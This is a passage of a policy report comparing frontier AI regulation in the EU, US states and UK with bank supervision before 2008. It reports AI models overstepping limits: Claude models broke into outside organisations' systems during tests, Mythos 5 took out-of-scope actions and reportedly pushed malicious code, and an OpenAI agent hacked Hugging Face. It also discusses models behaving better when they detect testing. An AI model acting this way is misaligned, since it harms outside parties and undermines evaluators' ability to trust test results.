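| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | 2024 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | July 2025 | Voluntary |
| California, SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
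| Illinois, SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| UK | No equivalent law | None |

The EU's duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Digital Omnibus law postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026, but according to the National Law Review, these duties kept their original dates.

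Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted frontier AI laws, but only California's SB 53 is already in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a law about disclosure, reporting and transparency. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating changes with legislators, who passed them the following March. The amended text follows California's almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts and lowers the fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a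 national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

Congress could still replace all three. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Both were still drafts in mid-September. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

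Federal officials have already influenced releases without such a law. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper by the advocacy group ARI, reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. The scheme gave the government more control over a release than any of the state laws do, but developers had no published standard to help them predict the government's decisions.

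### Five questions about each system

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the risks? | The Code names four, and the developer looks for others | The law defines catastrophic risk, and the developer decides whether its models pose it | As in California | The developer, with government research |
| Who sets the acceptable level? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
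| Who chooses the tests? | The developer, but the Commission can run its own | The developer | The developer | The developer, but a government institute runs its own by agreement |
| Who decides that the result is good enough? | The developer at release, but the Commission can disagree later | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| What can the authority do if it disagrees? | Demand safeguards, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer | Sue over false statements, missing reports or a breach of the developer's own framework | As in California, and add reporting requirements | Advise and publish |

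No authority in the table sets the acceptable level of risk in advance. The practical differences are mostly in the last row.

### The European Union

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Act defines these broadly, as risks that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation. Tests must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which excludes obviously outdated tests but leaves developers a wide choice where experts have not agreed on a standard one. The developer must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and "adequate" was also the key word in the FSA's Principles 3 and 4.

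The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that their models might pose.

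For each risk, the signatory defines tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do. It then explains how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If it decides the risk is unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead. It normally sends the AI Office a report on its reasoning before release. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than a similar model that has already been through the process, or the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

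These requirements are demanding, but most of them concern how a developer reaches and explains its decision. Two signatories could set different levels of acceptable risk and both satisfy the Code, as long as each documents its level properly. A developer may rely on the Code to show that it meets its duties under Article 55. One that does not sign has to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". European standards bodies may later replace the Code with formal standards, and a developer that follows those will be presumed to comply.

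*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, rather than rely on the developer's tests, when the developer's information is insufficient or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and can alert it to a risk.

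Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the developer to add safeguards if the evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply under Article 101. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

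The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and the Commission can make any resulting promises legally binding. This resembles the responsive regulation that Black expected under principles-based regulation. But dialogue takes time, and the Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release, so millions of people may be using the model before a disagreement is resolved.

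### California and New York

SB 53 is more exact than the AI Act about which harms matter. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of three things:

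- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be crimes such as murder or theft if a person had committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk is close to a bright-line rule, but it settles only what the developer must assess. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters. One is "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and review before release. A developer could meet the requirement on outside assessors by describing a very limited role for them.

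The law requires the developer to follow whatever framework it has written. California's Attorney General can sue it for failing to do so, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General can also sue over missing documents, unreported incidents and materially false statements about risk, although a developer has a defence if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The law gives no one the power to stop a release because the framework is too weak.

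Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that helps novices complete more than half the steps in making a known pathogen, while another promises only to "consider" that test result along with other evidence. Both then release a model that takes novices through 60% of the steps. The first has broken the law and the second probably has not, although the risk is the same. Financial firms faced a similar problem when the FSA fined Deutsche Bank for breaking an internal policy that was stricter than the rules. SB 53 makes it a general rule that developers can be penalized for breaking their own promises, so their lawyers have good reason to prefer vague ones.

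The maximum penalty is also small for companies of this size. It is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer the law classes as large, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. A California State Assembly committee's analysis said SB 53 relies on transparency and called it "a very light-touch approach", almost the same phrase that British politicians used with approval before the financial crisis. The analysis also described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

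Transparency may still be more effective than the fines. A developer has to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, so outsiders can criticise a poor test. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. The FSA's supervisors would have learned something from a similar source inside Northern Rock. But developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and outside experts are likely to need the redacted parts most.

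The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, another bright line, so a developer that reached the same capabilities with less computing would not have to follow it. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition of a covered model.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same ten matters. Its wording is slightly firmer, because a developer has to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Other differences affect the regulator more:

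| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it has happened |
| Who can change the three-month schedule for internal risk summaries | The developer, by notifying the state | The developer, with the regulator's agreement |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, then $3 million each |
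| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The Department of Financial Services is also New York's banking regulator. Its new office can write rules to implement the Act, including further reporting requirements, and can charge large developers for its costs. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the statement covers the developer's owners, addresses and contacts, not the model's safety. The office could become a well-informed supervisor over time, but like California's, it has no express power to decide that a developer has accepted too much risk.

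Illinois will add yearly outside audits, but the auditors will check whether companies comply with standards the companies set themselves, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. California has gone further with SB 813, which will let approved organisations independently assess AI systems starting in January 2027, but *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes the scheme as voluntary.

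### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law that requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks. A 2023 government white paper asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, to AI in their own fields, but did not make the principles legally binding. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it then delayed the planned bill.

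The UK's main public body for AI risk is the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its researchers test advanced models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. They choose their own tests and may find dangers that a developer missed. But if the developer disagrees, the institute can't order it to delay a release or add a safeguard.

At a summit in Seoul that the UK co-hosted in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, also promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk. They said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The agreement had no penalty for breaking the promise.

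### From a test result to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* shows how many judgments a single threshold can involve. In the version of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it can give meaningful help to novices, people with only a basic technical background, in creating a known threat. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards before release. Suppose a new model does well on questions about growing and handling a dangerous virus. The decision then goes through five steps:

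1. Staff run automated tests and compare the results with a score that suggests the model may have reached the threshold. They choose the questions, the score, and how hard to work at drawing out everything the model can do.
2. If the score is high enough, they can order slower and more expensive work, such as probing by biologists. They have to judge how far success in a test would help a real novice in a laboratory, and how much help is "meaningful".
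3. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own safety leaders, reads a report on the results. It can recommend treating the model as High, treating it as below the threshold, or doing more tests.
4. If the model is High, staff write a second report on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its users. The group judges whether these reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently. The framework gives no figure for what is sufficient.
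5. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI had to make this judgment in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as High and added the safeguards. Another company could have concluded from the same evidence that its model had not reached the threshold, released it with fewer safeguards, and still truthfully said that it had followed its framework.

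OpenAI's framework also lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI has to announce the change, judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than its competitor. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them.

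The same people can change the thresholds. The Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides, subject to the board. OpenAI used this freedom in April 2025 to remove persuasion from the severe risks that the framework tracked, and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Three months later, the EU's Code named harmful manipulation as one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. OpenAI signed the Code and so agreed to assess this risk, which is closely related to persuasion.

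### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

In its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic made one of the strictest promises of any developer, which was to pause training or deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It removed its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic separated what it planned to do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on the risks from its models.

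Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful developers continued might not make the world any safer. That may be true, and one company can't solve the problem alone. But Anthropic could have foreseen competition in 2023, and a commitment to pause is only useful if it holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anyone who had treated the promise as a fixed limit learned that the company could remove it when it began to matter more.

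SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, would not have prevented such a change. The law requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. After that, the Attorney General can enforce only the new version. ARI claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their safety commitments over the past two years, with no external standard to stop them. ARI campaigns for stricter federal law, so it has an interest in presenting the record this way, but Anthropic's change is a clear example.

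ARI also argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is true of the state laws but too strong if it includes the EU, where developers must mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they have promised. A developer that weakened its framework in the EU could still breach Article 55, even if it published the change and explained it well.

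### Principles, processes and developers' own calculations

Article 55 is mainly a principle, because the Commission can find that a developer has done too little even if the developer followed every step of its own procedure. The closest banking comparison is the FSA's supervision of large banks under Principles 3 and 4. In both cases the regulator has a vague standard and considerable power, and the standard's effect depends largely on the regulator's willingness to use them. The Code consists mostly of process-based rules. If the Commission came to treat a complete set of reports under the Code as sufficient proof of safety, Article 55 would add little to those rules.

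The laws in California and New York combine process-based rules with a duty to publish. The state authorities have less power than the FSA had, because they can't use a broad standard of adequacy against a developer that has followed a weak framework. The UK's testing arrangements depend on the companies' consent, which makes them closer to the SEC's programme for investment banks, though that programme at least set capital and liquidity requirements for the firms that joined.

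Developers' thresholds also partly resemble banks' internal models. But under Basel II a bank supplied only the estimates, while an AI developer chooses the test, the threshold and the safeguards that follow from the result. The developer's tests usually measure what a model can do, not the probability that someone will use it to cause a disaster, so the developer has no equivalent of a bank's estimated default rate to check against experience.

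When a bank estimated a lower risk of default, it was required to hold less capital. No AI law sets a numerical minimum that a low test result could reduce in this way, but SB 53 can have a similar effect indirectly because it requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a framework requires strong safeguards only above a certain threshold, a test that wrongly places a model below that threshold also reduces what the law requires of the developer.

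## Which parts of the banking lesson carry over to AI

Several writers have compared the regulation of frontier AI with that of banks before 2008. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system based on the Basel standards, calls the two problems structurally analogous and describes two gaps they share: discovering a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and examining AI models or banks one at a time misses dangers that build up across the industry. A 2026 post on the Oxford Law Blogs, whose author also wrote a working paper for the OECD, calls governments' current hesitation over digital and AI rules "a rerun" of what financial regulators went through. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, lists "overreliance on self-regulation" among the costly mistakes that technology regulators could avoid by studying finance.

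These authors compare whole systems, often to recommend a remedy. But some of the mechanisms that failed in banking carry over to AI better than others, so each needs its own comparison. Comparisons with no named author are inferences from the banking and AI records.

### A default rate and a finding that risk is low

The probability of default that a bank estimates for its borrowers has an exact meaning, and anyone with the loan records can later count how many defaulted. Behn and colleagues had those records for German banks, so they could show that the banks' estimates were too low.

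A frontier developer's finding is more often an argument in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several dangers, including misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The report bases its conclusion about misalignment on eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that Anthropic does not know about. Another is that existing measures are "somewhat likely" to prevent such misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

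Such phrases cover a wide range of probabilities even if everyone agrees roughly what they mean. Suppose "very unlikely" means anything from 2% to 10%, and "somewhat likely" anything from 60% to 80%, which leaves a 20% to 40% chance of the opposite. The chance of a catastrophe from this cause is then between 0.4% (2% × 20%) and 4% (10% × 40%). A year without a catastrophe would be consistent with either figure.

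The ratings also depend on facts that the developer may have wrong. A security blog's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also took a less favourable view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding that a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests, had left them weaker than it believed for eleven months.

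Because data was thin, banks could defend a range of answers, and those short of capital tended to choose the low end. A developer close to one of its own thresholds has a similar incentive, because crossing it can bring extra safeguards and scrutiny. The clearest case so far is Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

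METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

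This resembles a bank with four exceptions trying to avoid a fifth, but one case can't establish a bias. Begley and colleagues needed 497 quarterly reports to find the pattern at banks, and no known study of AI developers is comparable to the German study of banks' default estimates. OpenAI also applied its stricter safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that they were necessary, which is some evidence against such a bias. The incentive to underestimate risk carries over from banking, but nobody has measured how often AI developers act on it.

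### How much a clean record can prove

Banks had records of past defaults, although too few for their safest borrowers, whereas AI developers have no such record of catastrophic harm. They can only count trials in which nothing went badly wrong. Statisticians use a formula called the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the probability of harm from the number of such trials.

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of causing the harm, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials with no harm at all is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

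(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Claim about each trial | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Less than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If the harm never occurs in a thousand trials, the developer can support an upper bound of only 3 in 1,000 on its rate. If it occurs once, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

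A company that can run a model thousands of times a day could easily reach 3,000 trials, but the result applies to a single run, not a year of use. Suppose people use a model 10 million times a year, and the developer wants the chance of a catastrophe in that year to be below 1 in 1,000. The chance per use must then be below 1 in 10 billion, and the developer would need 30 billion trials without a catastrophe to support that.

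Trials are also seldom independent. Suppose 3,000 runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and a model that behaves well in a scenario once will always behave well in it. The developer then has only 100 independent trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. One mistake can also affect many tests in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

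Also, a clean record is good evidence only if the developer would have noticed failures. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million, used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged by a first scan, and found no other case of similar severity. If a search catches only half of all events, the developer needs twice as many clean trials for the same bound.

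The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic did not find it until August. In the meantime, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risk from that model, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. METR may still have been right, because the January incident was not a catastrophe and happened in a test. Even so, a model's record that seems clean may include incidents nobody has found yet.

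Tests can also differ from ordinary use in ways that make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the test ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models, so ordinary users would probably see such behaviour less often. Even for this one test, 43 runs narrow the true rate only to between about 11% and 35%, assuming the runs were independent.

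A model may also look safer than it is if it behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be more aware of being tested. If awareness explains their good results, those results are poor evidence of how the models behave outside tests. Banks did not have this problem with mortgages, because estimating a borrower's chance of default does not make the borrower more likely to repay.

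A developer can test the same model repeatedly under conditions it chooses, whereas no bank could rerun a recession. Developers also consider what a model is unable to do, rather than relying on trial counts alone. If a model lacks the ability to plan and carry out a long attack, it is safe in that respect however few trials anyone has run. But this argument gets weaker as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

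### What METR could confirm

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, so rules that rely on their risk judgments depend heavily on whether outsiders can check those judgments. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's view of Anthropic's misalignment finding in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

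Anthropic can't carry this agreement over to its later models, because a more capable model removes the main reason for it. Similarly, banks' good backtests helped little once markets stopped being calm.

METR's reviewers had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public report. These led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a careful reader would have been more reassured than they were. At Northern Rock, by contrast, the most important facts were public.

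METR called the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented but did not alter its conclusions.

METR had been similarly critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February finding that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. It objected to the small sample and the framing of a survey about how people used the model, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative (METR, 2026). METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. These reviews are fairly reassuring about the models so far, but less so about the process,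 because a company that reaches the right answer on weak evidence could reach a wrong one in the same way.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more access. According to Akinai's Japanese news report *Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like internal access* (2026), the company announced in October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The public still sees much less. METR could freely share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

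That reason is plausible, and bank supervisors also keep much of what they learn confidential. But they are public officials with legal powers, while METR's access depends on the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and is not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a centre it shares with some of them. Gyges argues that if METR were bound by the rules for accountants, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

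METR's published criticisms are some evidence of its independence, but they don't answer the objection about authority. Legal authority isn't always enough either. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which recommends bank supervision as a model for AI, concludes from the 2023 collapse of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse that "powers must be used, not merely held". This lesson fits the FSA's treatment of RBS better than the Credit Suisse case, because the Swiss supervisor had used many of its powers and expressed concerns for years.

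### A small group with shared methods

Principles work best when the people who apply them interpret them the same way. Frontier AI has some advantages here because it has few firms and many of the people who test and judge models already work together. Lawfare reports that every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, where members coordinate their risk management. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a single evaluator assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally.

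An evaluator that works with four developers can compare what each means by "low risk" and question a company that uses the phrase more loosely than the others. The evaluator and developers can also agree on what counts as a serious test. They have less right to decide how much risk is acceptable, because most of the people a catastrophe would harm are not part of the discussion. Consumers were likewise absent from most of the FSA's conversations with firms about what its principles required.

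An outsider may also misunderstand the group's conclusions, as newcomers to AIM could misread its rules. A California official deciding whether a developer had followed its safety framework could misread phrases that developers and evaluators had used among themselves for years.

The greater danger is a mistake that everyone shares. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models and trends. Anthropic's information included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days of access and ran only a few of its own tests, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. If none of the company's benchmarks measures a particular dangerous ability, an evaluator who starts from them will probably overlook it too.

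AI models also help to assess AI models, which has no close parallel in banking. Anthropic used Claude to look for incidents in transcripts and included Claude's review of the risk assessment in its August report. Claude can check far more material than people could read, but a flaw shared by several Claude models could affect both the model being assessed and the one reviewing the evidence.

So far, the group's members have not all come to think alike. METR has publicly disputed Anthropic's evidence, and the UK institute has disputed the company's explanation of its test results. Supervisors and bankers before 2008 would have benefited from more open disagreement about whether default risk deserved so much more attention than funding risk.

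### Objections from inside the companies

UBS's risk staff had low status and could not stop the bank's mortgage losses. Safety researchers at AI companies are probably in a stronger position, because their skills are scarce and their resignations attract public attention. These resignations are also some of the best public evidence of internal disagreement.

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. A company can therefore find its current models safe enough while some of its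 own staff are seriously alarmed about later ones.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). His job resembled that of a bank's compliance or risk staff more closely than most researchers' jobs do. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

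*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* treats such resignations as a pattern and attributes them to underinvestment in safety. The resignations are good evidence that the disagreements are serious but weaker evidence about who is right, since satisfied employees have no reason to resign publicly. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI safety warnings put the pace of development under scrutiny*, points out that researchers can agree about the dangers and still disagree about whether to continue. Their answers depend on the benefits they expect, their confidence in safeguards, and whether they think slowing one laboratory would slow the others. A resignation also removes a critic from the company, which may then hear less criticism.

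Managers have sometimes answered their critics at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute between Amodei and the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained, among other things, about a letter Anthropic wrote to Congress about the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The letter described them as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, a position the company later retreated from. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this and some other matters better, but he defended the changes to its safety framework, including the end of its unilateral commitments to pause, as necessary for flexibility.

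Northern Rock's executives also defended their main decisions, but they did so after the bank had failed. Managers of AI companies can still act on the criticism they are receiving. Critics can also compare the companies' conduct with a published framework, although most of the evidence that would settle the dispute remains inside the companies.

### Commercial and national races

Competition between banks rewarded optimistic estimates of risk. An AI developer that is optimistic about its tests can release a model sooner or with fewer restrictions. Lawfare lists competition among labs first among four problems any AI regulator would face.

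Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". He argues that Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build advanced AI responsibly, and that this works much better if Anthropic is at the frontier. If he is right, the company has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to keep up with its rivals. That makes it hard for anyone outside, and perhaps inside, to tell which motive led to a particular decision. Calvin cited deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on accelerating research. Amodei called these ordinary business and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, such as strict filters on biological questions, a delay to a Mythos model and support for SB 53.

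X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The month before, an agent it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's decision is evidence against the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But it came after an incident, just as banks became more careful after they had lost money. It does not show whether a company would slow down because of a danger that has not yet caused an incident, which is a harder test.

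Governments compete as well. The FSA feared that strict rules would drive wholesale banking from London to New York. An AI developer has less to gain by moving than a bank did, because the EU's duties apply to models offered in Europe wherever the company is based, but it can threaten to withhold a model from Europe. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs describes a general loss of nerve, with the EU postponing some rules for high-risk systems until 2028 and Washington turning to lighter regulation and trying to override state laws. That retreat has not extended to the EU's duties for the most capable models.

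London and New York competed for banks, but the AI rivalry with China also involves national security. Amodei counts support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China among Anthropic's costly decisions. Controls that preserve a lead might give American developers time to be careful. But a government that fears losing the lead has a reason to tolerate more risk from its own companies, and it may find that reason harder to admit than a wish to attract banks. Even the FSA's leaders described the political pressure on them only after the crisis.

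### Differences between banks and AI developers

Some differences make the banking record less relevant to AI, while others suggest that the same mistakes would do more harm.

| | Banks before 2008 | Frontier developers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | Many, of very different sizes | A handful | Supervisors could know each one well |
| Public guarantee | Deposit insurance and an expectation of rescue | No deposit guarantee | Removes one cause of excessive risk |
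| Speed of change | Credit cycles lasting years | Capability cycles lasting weeks to quarters | Leaves less time for judgment |
| Main quantity to check | A balance sheet that has to add up | Capability, which has no equivalent accounts | Makes numerical limits harder to enforce |
| Protection if the judgment is wrong | Capital, then public money | No comparable buffer | Makes an early mistake more serious |

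*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* makes the points about speed and accounts. METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 only twelve weeks after its evaluation of Mythos 5, while German supervisors approved banks' internal models over several years. A supervisor who took that long over an AI model would be judging one that its developer had replaced many times.

Even without a deposit guarantee or any expectation of a rescue, an AI developer's owners may accept more risk than the public would, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. If a catastrophe would cost the public £500 billion and bankrupt a developer worth £100 billion, the owners have no financial reason to take account of the other £400 billion.

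The British government could rescue RBS with public money, but money could not reverse a mass poisoning or recover a model that had escaped its developer's control. For the worst AI risks, the judgment made before release therefore has to provide much of the protection that capital provided in banking.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes giving AI its own ratios, tiers and buffers, but concedes that they would be "estimates layered on estimates" and might give false assurance by looking rigorous without the conditions that make such tools work in finance. It treats them as measurements to test and correct in pilot exercises, not as limits regulators could already rely on. Even with decades of accounts and default records behind the Basel formula, banks and their supervisors put too much confidence in its results.

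## Ways to check a firm's own risk judgment

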